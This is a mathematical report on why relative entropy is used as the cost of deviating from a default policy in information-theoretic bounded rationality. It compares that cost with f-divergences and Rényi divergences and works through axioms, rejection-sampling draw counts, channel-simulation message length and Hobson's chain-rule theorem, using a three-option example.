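# Why relative entropy is used as the cost of deviating from a default policy, and what changes under other divergences

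## Default policies and the cost of leaving them

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents decide when time, information and computing power are limited. One branch of it, built on information theory, describes a decision as a change of probabilities. An agent starts from a default policy q, a probability distribution over its options: the chances with which it would pick each one if it spent nothing on deliberation. Having weighed the options' utilities U, it chooses by another distribution, p. Moving from q to p has a cost, and the usual measure of that cost is relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence:

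D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

The sum runs over the options x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. In coding terms, D(p‖q) is the average extra length per message when a code designed to be as short as possible for options drawn from q is used for options drawn from p.

The agent picks p to maximize expected utility minus β times D(p‖q), where β is the utility lost per unit of relative entropy. Relative entropy is one of many functions that are zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. This report explains why it is used and what would change with another function.

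### Why the cost depends on two distributions

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope choosing which way to flee from a predator. If it compared every possible path, the predator would catch it before it finished. Classical expected utility theory ignores the effort of comparing options and assumes that the agent always finds the best one.

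Subtracting the cost of thinking from the utility of each option fails as a general solution, as Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) explain in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. Utility minus cost is just a new utility function, and maximizing it is typically harder than the original problem. The agent would then have to count the cost of thinking about costs, and so on without end. The paper avoids this regress by describing the decision from outside. The agent tries to maximize U, runs out of resources at a moment it cannot foresee, and commits to whatever policy it has reached. To an observer, the agent seems to have deliberately traded utility against a cost, although it need not have calculated that cost.

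The cost must depend on the default policy as well as the final policy p, because the same final behavior can take very different amounts of work. Turning left at a junction takes no thought for someone who does it out of habit, but it does for someone who habitually turns right. A cost that depended only on p would be the same for both people.

In the navigation study *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts*, the default policy is the one participants learned in the training phase, and relative entropy from that policy is the "control information" needed to act differently. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same quantity to predict that an agent reacts quickly in states that need little departure from its usual mix of actions, and more slowly in states that need a highly specialized response. A link between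 deviation and response time is a reason to want a cost that grows with distance from the default, but it doesn't single out relative entropy, since other divergences grow with distance too.

A physical argument also gives a logarithmic cost. Ortega and Braun consider a gas particle in a box at constant temperature. Confining it to a fraction r of the volume takes work proportional to −log r. The conversion factor between information and work differs between devices (they compare the particle with a coin, a door and a train), so the argument does not determine the coefficient β.

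### The free energy and its maximum

The agent's objective, the free energy, is

F(p) = Σ p(x) U(x) − β Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ), with β > 0.

Take a finite set of options and suppose that q(x) is positive for each of them. (An option with default probability zero would cost infinitely much to choose, so it may as well not be there.) Define

Z = Σ q(x) exp( U(x)/β ) and t(x) = q(x) exp( U(x)/β ) / Z.

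The policy t is the exponential tilt of q: each default probability times a factor that grows exponentially with utility, rescaled so that the total is one. Taking logarithms gives U(x) = β log( t(x)/q(x) ) + β log Z. Substitute this for U(x) in the free energy and the terms in q cancel, leaving

F(p) = β log Z − β D(p‖t).

Relative entropy is never negative. This follows from the inequality log r ≤ r − 1, applied to r = t(x)/p(x) and averaged over p, and equality holds only when p and t coincide. So the free energy has a single maximum, at p = t, and its height is

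β log Z = β log E_q[ exp(U/β) ],

where E_q is the average under the default policy. This maximum is the value of the decision problem, or its certainty equivalent: the sure payoff that is worth as much to the agent as facing the choice.

*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) derives the same policy in the more common way, with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, and gets uniqueness from the strict convexity of relative entropy in p. The identity above also gives the exact loss from using any other policy p, which is β D(p‖t). Setting p = q shows that deliberation, net of its cost, is worth β D(q‖t) to the agent.

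When β is very large, the penalty for deviating outweighs the gain in utility, so the chosen policy tends to q and the value tends to the default's expected utility. As β falls to zero, the agent becomes perfectly rational, the policy concentrates on the options with the highest utility, and the value tends to that utility. Ortega and colleagues write the limiting policy as uniform over the best options, which is correct only if the default gives those options equal probability. Otherwise, they keep their default proportions.

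Notation differs between the sources. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) uses α for the quantity written β here, while the 2015 paper uses α for the reciprocal of that quantity and the 2012 paper uses β for the reciprocal.

With a uniform default, the tilt is the multinomial logit model, which economists commonly use to describe random choice. Mattsson and Weibull's *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* derives this model by assuming that a decision maker must make an effort to avoid mistakes when carrying out a choice, and that the disutility of this effort is subtracted from the payoff.

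### Three options

Let q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and U = (0, 1, 2), so the default favors the worst option. At β = 1, the weights q(x) exp(U(x)) are 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478. They add up to Z = 2.793, and dividing each weight by Z gives the policy in the middle row below.

| β | Chosen policy | Expected utility | Relative entropy (nats) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.0000, 0.0001, 0.9999) | 2.000 | 1.609 | 1.839 |
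| 1 | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 |
| 10 | (0.465, 0.308, 0.227) | 0.762 | 0.003 | 0.731 |

The default policy has an expected utility of 0.7 and no deliberation cost. At β = 1, deliberation adds 0.650 to expected utility at a cost of 0.323, for a net gain of 0.327. Always choosing the best option at the same β gives a utility of 2 at a cost of log(1/0.2) = 1.609, which leaves 0.391, less than the default's 0.7.

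Ortega and colleagues also describe a search procedure that produces the tilt without computing Z. The agent draws an option from q and accepts it with probability exp( (U(x) − U_max)/β ), where U_max is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. In the example the acceptance probabilities are 0.135, 0.368 and 1, and the agent needs 2.645 draws on average.

Relative entropy is only one component of the log search effort under this procedure. In the example, the search takes 2.645 samples, and the logarithm of that number is 0.973, about three times the relative entropy of 0.323. The derivation by Ortega and colleagues shows that the remaining 0.650 is the average shortfall from the best utility. A count of samples is therefore not enough to justify using relative entropy as the deviation cost.

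### Other costs that vanish at the default

The broadest family in common use is the f-divergences:

D_f(p‖q) = Σ q(x) f( p(x)/q(x) ), with f convex and f(1) = 0.

An f-divergence is the average of a penalty f(t) over options drawn from the default policy q, where t = p/q is the ratio of an option's new probability to its old one. According to Sason's *On f-Divergences* (2018), Ali and Silvey, Csiszár, and Morimoto introduced the family independently in the early 1960s. Relative entropy has f(t) = t log t. Setting f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, the sum of (p − q)²/q, which is familiar from statistical tests. Setting f(t) = |t − 1| gives total variation, the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Setting f(t) = −log t gives reversed relative entropy, D(q‖p), which averages log(q/p) over the default policy. Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f doesn't change the divergence,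 because the ratios p/q average to one under q.

Tsallis relative entropy of order α is the f-divergence

T_α(p‖q) = ( Σ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α) − 1 ) / (α − 1), for α > 0 and α ≠ 1.

Tsallis relative entropy is relative entropy with a power function in place of the logarithm, as *On uniqueness theorems for Tsallis entropy and Tsallis relative entropy* makes explicit. Its order, α, controls how fast the penalty rises for options that the agent makes much more likely than the default policy does. At α = 2 it equals the chi-squared divergence. As α tends to 1 it becomes relative entropy, because the derivative of Σ p^α q^(1−α) with respect to α at α = 1 is Σ p log(p/q). The divergence is named after the physicist Constantino Tsallis, but Csiszár (2008), in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures*, credits Havrda and Charvát with the underlying entropies, and Sason calls the same divergence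 Hellinger divergence of order α.

Rényi divergence starts from the same sum and takes its logarithm:

R_α(p‖q) = log( Σ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence is the log of a generalized average of the ratio p/q, taken under p, and higher orders give more weight to the largest ratios. At order 1, defined by continuity, it is relative entropy. At infinite order only the largest ratio counts, and the divergence is log max p(x)/q(x). Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, point out that the order makes no difference if the agent only rules some options out and keeps the rest in their default proportions. Every Rényi divergence then equals minus the log of the total default probability of the remaining options.

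For a fixed order, the Rényi and Tsallis divergences are increasing functions of each other, so they rank policies identically by distance from the default. But they are not interchangeable as costs, because the agent subtracts the cost from utility, which makes the size of each increment matter as well as the ranking.

Here is how far the policy chosen at β = 1 lies from the default by each measure:

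| Cost | Value for p = (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) |
|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 0.323 |
| Reversed relative entropy | 0.327 |
| Total variation | 0.658 |
| Tsallis, order 1/2 | 0.159 |
| Tsallis, order 2 (chi-squared) | 0.748 |
| Rényi, order 1/2 | 0.166 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.558 |
| Rényi, infinite order | 0.973 |

Under a divergence other than relative entropy, the best policy is generally no longer an exponential tilt. Adjusting β can't undo this change, though it could absorb a constant factor between two costs. The framework still works with other divergences. Ortega (2026), in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*, starts with relative entropy and then replaces it with a general f-divergence, a class he chooses for mathematical convenience.

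### What could single out one cost

Suppose a cost only has to rise as deliberation moves the agent away from its default. Gottwald and Braun (2019) make this idea precise in *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty*. The default q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) can be represented by ten equally likely tickets, five for the first option, three for the second and two for the third. Deliberation makes the tickets unequally likely. The tilt at β = 1, for example, gives each ticket a probability of 0.036 if it is for the first option, 0.097 if it is for the second and 0.265 if it is for the third. One policy is closer to the default than another if shifting probability from more likely tickets to less likely ones, and reshuffling the tickets where necessary, can turn the second policy into the first. Gottwald and Braun require a cost to respect this ordering and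 to be zero at q. Every f-divergence with a strictly convex f meets both requirements.

The ordering leaves many pairs of policies unranked, and different cost functions can rank those pairs differently. Let policy A be (0.625, 0.375, 0), which drops the third option, and policy B be (0.35, 0.20, 0.45), which more than doubles its probability. Relative entropy is 0.223 for A and 0.159 for B, so A is the larger departure by that measure. Chi-squared divergence is 0.250 for A and 0.391 for B, which makes B the larger departure. The idea of a cost for leaving the default doesn't determine which ranking is right.

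Theorists narrow the choice to one cost by adding axioms, which they apply to different things. Ortega and Braun (2011) apply theirs to utility. They require gains in utility to depend on probabilities, be additive, and increase with probability, which forces utility to be a logarithm of probability. Other axioms apply directly to the cost, such as requiring the cost of a decision made in stages to equal the sum of the stages' costs. Csiszár distinguishes these results from work that places axioms on the rule for selecting a distribution, given a prior guess and some constraints, without assuming a cost. The divergence then follows as the quantity that the rule minimizes. Axioms can also apply to the value, meaning how an agent ranks whole decision problems against each other.

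We can observe how often an agent makes each choice and, to some extent, what it would pay to face one decision rather than another, but we can't observe a deviation cost directly. An axiom about that cost therefore needs support either from its consequences for behavior or from a model of the computation behind it. Csiszár recalls that Shannon took a similar view of his axioms for entropy. Shannon thought they gave the definition some plausibility, but that its real justification was its usefulness.

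## Deriving utility as the logarithm of a probability

One route to relative entropy starts from utility and reaches the cost only at the end. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, assume that an agent's probabilities reveal what it wants: if it is more likely to choose A than B, then A is more desirable to it. They look for a utility U(A|B), the utility of event A given event B, that depends only on the conditional probability P(A|B). It must have three properties:

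1. U(A|B) is a real number.
2. Utility is additive: U(A and B | C) = U(A|C) + U(B | A and C) − c, for some constant c.
3. Utility rises with probability: U(A|B) > U(C|D) exactly when P(A|B) > P(C|D).

Ortega and Braun illustrate additivity with coffee and a croissant. The utility of having both is the utility of the coffee, plus the utility of the croissant to someone who already has coffee, minus c, the utility of an event that is certain to happen. The value of c is arbitrary because only differences in utility matter.

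These axioms must exclude impossible events. If an event of probability zero had a finite utility, additivity would give every possible event the same utility, which contradicts the third property.

### From the axioms to the logarithm

Let f be the function that turns a probability into a utility, and let g = f − c. Take any p and q that are above 0 and at most 1. Some probability space contains an event A with probability p and an event B with probability q given A, so P(A and B) = pq. Additivity then becomes

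g(pq) = g(p) + g(q).

Setting p = q = 1 gives g(1) = 0, and applying the equation repeatedly gives g(pⁿ) = n g(p). Since g rises with probability, g(p) is negative whenever p is below 1.

Now fix p and q, both below 1. The powers 1, q, q², … fall toward zero, so for every whole number n there is an m with

q^(m+1) < pⁿ ≤ q^m.

Take logarithms and divide by n log q, a negative number, which reverses the inequalities:

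m/n ≤ log p / log q < (m+1)/n.

Applying g to the same powers, and dividing by the negative number n g(q), gives

m/n ≤ g(p) / g(q) < (m+1)/n.

So the two ratios always lie in the same interval of width 1/n. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, the interval runs from 0.5 to 0.6 when n is 10, and from 0.575 to 0.576 when n is 1,000. As n grows the width shrinks to nothing, and the ratios must be equal. Holding q fixed and writing β for g(q)/log q, which is positive, we get g(p) = β log p. Hence

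U(A|B) = β log P(A|B) + c, with β > 0.

(Ortega and Braun write α for this β, and β for c. They also print the first inequality the other way round, which no m can satisfy when q is below 1, but their conclusion stands.)

### What each assumption contributes

Additivity gives the equation g(pq) = g(p) + g(q). Its only solutions are multiples of log p, apart from some highly irregular functions that don't rise steadily with probability. The third axiom excludes those functions and makes β positive. A different rule for combining utilities would give a different g. For instance, g(pq) = g(p) + g(q) + k g(p) g(q) would give a power function of the form (p^s − 1)/k.

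The proof also works only if the same function f applies to every probability space. In a single space with two outcomes, of probability 1/3 and 2/3, additivity barely restricts the utilities, because neither outcome contains a smaller possible event. With c = 0, utilities of −5 and −1 have all three properties, but their ratio is 5, while logarithmic utilities would have a ratio of 2.71.

In 2011, Ortega and Braun restated the axioms for gains in utility, which removes the constant c. They define the gain from A given B as U(A and B) − U(B). Additivity then holds automatically, because the gain from C to "A and C" plus the gain from "A and C" to "A and B and C" always equals the gain from C to "A and B and C". The derivation therefore rests on the strong assumption that a gain depends only on the probability P(A|B). For example, a fair coin landing heads would have to bring the same gain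 as the success of a treatment that works half the time, whatever was at stake in each.

Ortega and Braun (2009) first stated the result for rewards, in *A conversion between utility and information*. They use the same three properties without the constant and obtain r = k log P. An event that is certain has reward zero, an impossible event has reward minus infinity, and every other event has a negative reward. They reserve "utility" for the average reward per step of a sequence.

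In the 2009 paper, relative entropy is a penalty for bad forecasts, not a cost of changing policy. In one example, an agent learns to predict a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Its expected reward per toss is the negative of a sum: the coin's entropy plus the relative entropy between the coin's true probabilities and the agent's forecast. As the agent learns, the relative entropy falls to zero and the expected reward rises to −0.325 nats.

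Mathematical economists had earlier noticed that utility and entropy are similar. *Utility and entropy* (De Miguel, Mehta and colleagues, 2001) studied the similarity, and a follow-up, *Representations of ordered semigroups and the Physical concept of Entropy* (Candeal, de Miguel and colleagues, 2004), treats entropy as a numerical scale that respects an ordering and adds up when systems combine. Positive probabilities have the same structure because they are ordered and combine by multiplication. The logarithm is the only increasing scale, up to a constant factor, that turns this multiplication into addition.

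### How relative entropy enters

So far the result concerns one set of probabilities, and the deviation cost needs two. Ortega and Braun bridge the gap with a quantity they call free utility, which is expected utility plus β times the entropy of the policy:

J(p) = Σ p(x) U(x) − β Σ p(x) log p(x).

Suppose the utilities follow the logarithmic rule U(x) = β log P(x) + c for some probabilities P. Substituting this into the free utility gives J(p) = c − β D(p‖P), which is highest at p = P, where it equals c.

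Now let the agent start from the default policy q. By the same rule, it behaves as if it had the utility β log q(x) + c. A task then adds a new utility U(x). The free utility of the total is

J(p) = Σ p(x) [ U(x) + β log q(x) + c ] − β Σ p(x) log p(x)

= Σ p(x) U(x) − β Σ p(x) log( p(x)/q(x) ) + c.

Before the task arrived, the highest attainable free utility was c. Subtracting c from the free utility with the task included leaves expected utility minus β times D(p‖q), which is the free energy. The relative entropy comes from adding the old utilities, β log q, to the entropy term, −β log p.

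In the example from the previous section, q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), U = (0, 1, 2) and β = 1. With c = 0, the default's implicit utilities are −0.693, −1.204 and −1.609. Adding the new utilities gives −0.693, −0.204 and 0.391. Exponentiating these sums gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, the same weights that produced the exponential tilt.

The derivation assumes that β is the same before and after the task. Suppose instead that the implicit utilities reflect a β of 1 but the agent now deliberates with a β of 0.5. Even if the task adds no utility, the agent's best policy changes from q to one proportional to q², or (0.658, 0.237, 0.105), and the penalty on its policy is no longer relative entropy from q. Ortega and Braun place the same condition, a constant conversion factor, on their physical interpretation of the difference in free utility as the work needed to change a system's state.

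### Is the probable desirable?

The third axiom equates the probable with the desirable, which fits some defaults badly because a default may reflect habit or which options are easiest to reach. The agent in the example picks the worst option half the time, so the logarithmic rule gives that option the highest implicit utility of the three. Calling β log q a measure of habit instead would leave the algebra unchanged, but the axioms would no longer be about what the agent wants, and we would need another reason to think that habits add to utilities on a common scale.

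The axiom that more probable events have higher utility can also be reversed. In 2011 Ortega and Braun added a version for an adversary, who gives more probability to events with lower utility. The same proof then gives a logarithm with a negative coefficient. They use the coefficient to model an agent's attitude to its environment. For example, if the environment gives the agent 0 or 2 with equal probability, the expected utility is 1. The agent values this gamble at 0.566 if it treats the environment as an adversary with a coefficient of −1, and at 1.434 if it treats the environment as an ally with a coefficient of +1.

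A deeper difficulty concerns the utility of "A or B". For events that can't both happen, the rewards in the 2009 paper satisfy

exp( r(A or B) ) = exp( r(A) ) + exp( r(B) ),

so "A or B" is always better than A and better than B. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), also assigns desirabilities to events, but there the desirability of "A or B" is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities. Jeffrey's rule suits the idea of utility as the value of news. Hearing that a friend has broken an arm or a leg is better than hearing that it was the worse of the two and worse than hearing that it was the milder one. Under the logarithmic rule it would be better news than either.

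For the first two options in the example, with implicit utilities of −0.693 and −1.204, the logarithmic rule gives "option one or option two" a utility of log 0.8 = −0.223, while Jeffrey's average gives −0.885. The difference, 0.662, is the entropy of the choice between them, given their relative probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. In general, the logarithmic utility of a set of outcomes is the Jeffrey average plus β times the entropy within the set. This entropy term, which Jeffrey's average omits, later becomes part of the deviation cost.

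Jeffrey's theory and the logarithmic rule also value the certain event differently. Jeffrey gives it the average desirability of everything that might happen, so good news ranks above it and bad news below. Under the logarithmic rule, no event is better than the certain one.

The logarithmic rule makes more sense if "A or B" means a menu from which the agent will choose, since an extra option can then help. But to a perfectly rational agent, a menu is worth only as much as its best item. The rule values a two-item menu above its best item by at most β log 2, and this surplus disappears as β falls to zero. On this reading, the axioms describe an agent that already chooses with some randomness, so they can't explain the randomness.

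### What remains undetermined

The axioms leave β free, as a converse theorem in the 2009 paper shows. Multiplying any list of desirabilities for a finite set of outcomes by any positive number, then adding a suitable constant, gives a list of log probabilities. So the utilities (0, 1, 2) are compatible with every value of β, and each value gives a different policy. Doubling both the utilities and β leaves the policy unchanged, so choice frequencies alone determine only the ratio U/β.

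The logarithm also does not determine what the agent maximizes. Ortega and Braun define the free utility and then show that it has the right maximum, but many other functions have their maximum in the same place. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, point out that one can construct an objective of this kind for any given policy, and Ortega and colleagues make the same point in a footnote.

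In the example, the policy chosen at β = 1, (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), maximizes expected utility minus relative entropy when the utilities are (0, 1, 2). It also maximizes expected utility minus chi-squared divergence when the utilities are (0.716, 1.946, 5.291), because the derivative of that divergence with respect to p(x) is 2p(x)/q(x), which equals the utility of each option x. Both lists of utilities rank the options in the same order. An observer who saw only this decision could not tell the two agents apart. Recovering the cost from behavior requires fixing the form of the objective and knowing how the policy responds to many different utilities.

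The same free-energy objective can describe an agent that economizes on deliberation or one that is cautious toward an opponent. Ortega and Lee show that maximizing free energy is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary. The agent picks p, and the adversary then subtracts a cost C(x) from each option's utility, incurring a penalty that grows exponentially with C(x). The adversary's best costs are β log(p/q), apart from a constant that depends on how the penalty is scaled. At the agent's best policy in the example, these costs are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. They leave every option with a net utility of 1.027, so the agent is indifferent among them.

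### The derivation from random search

Ortega and colleagues later gave a derivation that starts from cost. An agent knows that its target A lies within a larger set B. It draws points at random from B until one lands in A. The number of draws, N, has a geometric distribution with success probability Pr(A|B), so the expected number is 1/Pr(A|B).

They then define a decision complexity C(A|B), the cost of specifying A given B, with three properties:

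1. It is a continuous function f of Pr(A|B).
2. It is additive over nested sets: if A lies within B and B within D, then C(A|D) = C(B|D) + C(A|B).
3. It falls as Pr(A|B) rises.

Since Pr(A|D) = Pr(B|D) Pr(A|B), the second property again gives f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). The earlier proof applies with the sign reversed, and

C(A|B) = −β log Pr(A|B) = β log E[N].

Additivity makes the cost proportional to the logarithm of the average number of draws in a direct search. Suppose B fills a tenth of D, and A fills a tenth of B. Searching D directly for A takes 100 draws on average. An agent that first finds B and can then draw from B alone averages 10 draws per step, or 20 in total. The additive cost is the same for both procedures, so it does not measure the number of draws in either. Ortega and colleagues interpret it as proportional to the number of bits needed to specify the choice.

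To apply this to policies, they represent the default by a set Q and the chosen policy by a smaller set P inside it. The options divide Q into regions. The default probability q(x) is the share of Q that lies in region x, and p(x) is the share of P that lies there. Let a(x) be the fraction of region x that P keeps. The part of P in region x is then a fraction q(x)a(x) of Q, and it is also p(x) Pr(P|Q). Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives, for every option,

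−log Pr(P|Q) = −log a(x) + log( p(x)/q(x) ).

In the example, P keeps 0.135 of the first region, 0.368 of the second and all of the third:

| Option | q | a | p | −log a | log(p/q) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.179 | 2 | −1.027 | 0.973 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.368 | 0.292 | 1 | −0.027 | 0.973 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.529 | 0 | 0.973 | 0.973 |

Averaging over p and multiplying by β gives the decomposition in the 2015 paper:

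C(P|Q) = β Σ p(x) [ −log a(x) ] + β D(p‖q).

The total complexity is the average complexity of searching within a region plus a relative-entropy term, which Ortega and colleagues attribute to uncertainty about which option will result. They then define the utility of an option as a constant minus its own complexity. Reversing the signs in the decomposition gives the free energy.

In the free energy, utility is meant to represent what the agent wants, and relative entropy the cost of deviating from the default policy. Under this definition, both terms are parts of a single search cost, and an option has high utility because the agent can find its target quickly within that region. The link between desirability and probability in the 2010 axioms reappears here as a link between desirability and ease of search.

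The relative-entropy term also depends on the weights we use to average the rows. The sum in the table is the same in every row, so averaging with any weights gives a valid identity. Weighting by q gives 1.3 for the first term and −0.327 for the second, which is the negative of the reversed relative entropy. Weighting by p is natural if we want the first term to be the agent's expected utility, but we impose that requirement on the objective, and it does not follow from the search.

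Ortega and colleagues turn the identity into an optimization problem by holding the utilities fixed and letting p vary. The right-hand side of the decomposition is smallest at the correct policy. But in the search model, q and the fractions a(x) already determine p, which must be proportional to q(x)a(x). The other policies in the comparison don't correspond to any search with those fractions, so the optimization is an addition to the search model.

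### Counting the draws

Rejection sampling, the accept-or-redraw procedure described in the previous section, is this search carried out option by option, with a(x) = exp( (U(x) − U_max)/β ) as the probability of accepting option x. The chance of accepting any given draw is Z exp(−U_max/β), so the expected number of draws is exp(U_max/β)/Z. Since p(x)/q(x) = exp(U(x)/β)/Z under the exponential tilt, this is the ratio p/q for the best option, and therefore the largest ratio:

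E[N] = max p(x)/q(x), and log E[N] = R_∞(p‖q).

The logarithm of the expected draws is the Rényi divergence of infinite order, not relative entropy.

A cleverer acceptance rule would not help. Goc and Flamich (2024), in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*, prove that no procedure of this type can use fewer draws on average, even if it takes account of everything it has drawn so far. Let K be the number of the draw that the agent accepts. Then

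p(x) = Σ_k Pr(K = k and draw k is x) ≤ Σ_k Pr(K ≥ k and draw k is x) = q(x) Σ_k Pr(K ≥ k) = q(x) E[K].

The third step works because the agent decides whether to make draw k before it sees the result. So E[K] is at least p(x)/q(x) for every option, including the one with the largest ratio.

How far apart the two measures are depends on β:

| β | Expected draws | Log of expected draws | Relative entropy |
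|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.000 | 1.609 | 1.609 |
| 1 | 2.645 | 0.973 | 0.323 |
| 10 | 1.135 | 0.127 | 0.003 |

The log of the number of draws and the relative entropy agree when the agent almost always takes the best option. When the agent deliberates very little, the log of the number of draws is about 40 times the relative entropy.

In some problems the gap is harmless. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million options with a uniform default and utilities x², for x evenly spaced between 0 and 1. The number of options inspected rose roughly in proportion to 1/β. Approximating the sums by integrals shows that, as β becomes small, the expected number of draws approaches 2/β and relative entropy approaches log(2/β) − 1. Relative entropy is then one nat less than the logarithm of the expected number of draws, so each further increase in rationality raises both by the same amount.

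Relative entropy and the number of draws needed for exact sampling can differ much more when some options are rare. Suppose an option has a default probability of one in a million and the agent raises it to one in a thousand, leaving the others in their default proportions. The relative entropy is 0.006 nats, but exact sampling takes 1,000 draws on average.

The same problem arises when sampling whole responses from a language model. According to *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), the running time of exact rejection sampling from a reference model scales with the largest ratio of target to reference probability over all possible responses. The ratio for a sequence is the product of the ratios at each step. If the agent in the example made its decision ten times and sampled complete ten-step plans, it would need about 16,800 draws per accepted plan. Sampling each decision separately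 would take about 26 draws in total. The relative entropy is 3.23 nats in both cases.

Relative entropy does have a role in search if the agent can tolerate error. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, ask how many draws an agent needs so that no event's probability is off by more than ε. If we know only the relative entropy D, about exp(D/ε) draws are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and in the worst case the agent needs about that many. But the result also covers other f-divergences, and knowing the chi-squared divergence instead gives a bound of about χ²/ε draws, so approximate sampling doesn't single out relative entropy either. If the penalty were the logarithm of the number of draws needed for exact sampling, it would depend on the largest ratio p/q, which leads to policies that cap the ratio instead of tilting exponentially.

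### What relative entropy does measure

Relative entropy is closer to the length of a message than to the length of a search. In channel simulation, also called relative entropy coding, a sender and a receiver share a long list of random draws from q. Only the sender knows p, but the goal is for the receiver to end up with a sample from p. The sender can search the list by rejection sampling and transmit only the position K of the accepted draw.

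Goc and Flamich show that the entropy of K, which is the average number of bits needed to record it to within one bit, is never below D(p‖q). With D in bits, a sampler that accepts draws as early as possible keeps it below

D + log₂(D + 1) + 2.9.

For a single decision, the additional terms can be larger than D. The relative entropy in the example is 0.466 bits, so the upper limit is 3.9 bits. Over many decisions, the overhead per decision becomes negligible. For 100 independent copies of the example, coded together, D is 46.6 bits and the upper limit is 55.0 bits, or 0.55 bits per decision. As the number of copies grows, the number of bits per decision approaches 0.466. However, producing such a short message requires finding an acceptable 100-step plan in the shared list, which would take about 10^42 draws on average.

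For one-off decisions, a quantity that Goc and Flamich call the channel simulation divergence gives a tighter lower bound on the entropy of K than relative entropy does. It equals −∫ w(h) log₂ w(h) dh, where w(h) is the default probability of the options whose ratio p/q is at least h. In the example it is 1.08 bits, more than twice the relative entropy. Hill, Alajaji and colleagues (2026), in *Rejection Sampling is Optimal for Relative Entropy Coding*, note that the two quantities are equal only when p/q is constant wherever p is positive, which means that the agent rules out some options and keeps the rest in their default proportions.

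Hill and colleagues also show that ordinary rejection sampling can come close to the shortest possible message, despite its many draws. Encoding the position of the accepted draw in the obvious way takes about log₂ M bits, where M is the largest ratio p/q. But the receiver has the same list and can calculate each draw's probability of acceptance. A code that uses this information comes within 1.44 bits of a lower bound that holds for every method. The bound is an average of channel simulation divergences, so relative entropy is exact only in special cases or in the long run.

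Even the long-run result depends on how the agent is penalized for message length. If each bit adds the same penalty, the average length matters, and relative entropy is the right limit. *Communication Complexity of Exact Sampling under Rényi Information* (2025) considers a penalty that grows exponentially with message length, and finds that the leading term in the bounds is then a Rényi divergence.

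## Splitting a decision into stages

For a single decision, neither the number of draws nor the length of a message singles out relative entropy. Another approach is to set aside the search procedure and consider how the cost of a whole decision should relate to the costs of its parts.

A diner can choose a dish straight from the menu, or first decide between fish and meat and then pick a dish of that kind. If both routes lead to every dish with the same probabilities, it seems natural that they should have the same deviation cost. The categories may exist only in the modeler's mind, and a cost that changed with them would reflect how the choice was modeled rather than what the diner did.

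### The chain rule

Divide the options into categories. Let P and Q be the probabilities of the categories under the chosen policy and the default, and let p_i and q_i be the two policies' probabilities for the options within category i, once the agent is in it. The chain rule is the requirement

C(p, q) = C(P, Q) + Σ P_i C(p_i, q_i).

The agent pays for choosing a category, and then pays for choosing within the category it has reached. Relative entropy obeys the rule because each option's log ratio splits in two:

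log( p(x)/q(x) ) = log( P_i/Q_i ) + log( p_i(x)/q_i(x) ).

Averaging over p gives the chain rule. In the running example, with q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and p = (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), we can group the second and third options into one category. Its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.821, which gives a relative entropy of 0.223. Within the category, the agent moves from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.356, 0.644), which gives a relative entropy of 0.121. This second term is weighted by 0.821, the probability that the agent chooses the category, so the total is 0.223 + 0.100 = 0.323. Computing the relative entropy directly from p and q gives the same value.

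The rule also has a practical justification. If splitting a decision into stages lowered its cost, an agent could exploit this by inventing categories, and C(p, q) would overstate the cost it has to incur. If splitting raised the cost, the agent would avoid categories, and an observer who modeled the choice in stages would overestimate the cost.

### Hobson's theorem

The physicist Arthur Hobson proved in 1969 that the chain rule and a few milder assumptions determine the cost up to a constant factor. Furuichi (2008), in *An axiomatic characterization of a two-parameter extended relative entropy*, lists Hobson's assumptions:

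1. The cost changes continuously with p and q.
2. Renaming the options in the same way under p and q leaves the cost unchanged.
3. The cost obeys the chain rule. (Hobson states it for two categories, and repeated use extends it to any number.)
4. Keeping the default costs nothing: C(q, q) = 0.
5. The cost of narrowing N equally likely options to M equally likely ones rises with N and falls with M.

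The only costs with all five properties are those of the form k D(p‖q), with k > 0. The proof starts with equally likely options, then extends the result to rational probabilities and finally to arbitrary ones.

Take N equally likely options, of which the agent keeps M, still equally likely. Put the M survivors in one category and the rest in another. Choosing the category takes the agent from (M/N, 1 − M/N) to (1, 0). Within the surviving category nothing changes, so there is no further cost. The cost of narrowing therefore depends only on the fraction M/N, and we can call it L(M/N). Now suppose the agent keeps only K of the M survivors. Choosing the category costs the same as before, and the choice within it costs L(K/M), so

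L(K/N) = L(M/N) + L(K/M).

L turns products of fractions into sums, and by the fifth assumption it decreases as the fraction increases. The squeezing argument in the previous section then gives L(r) = −k log r, with k > 0.

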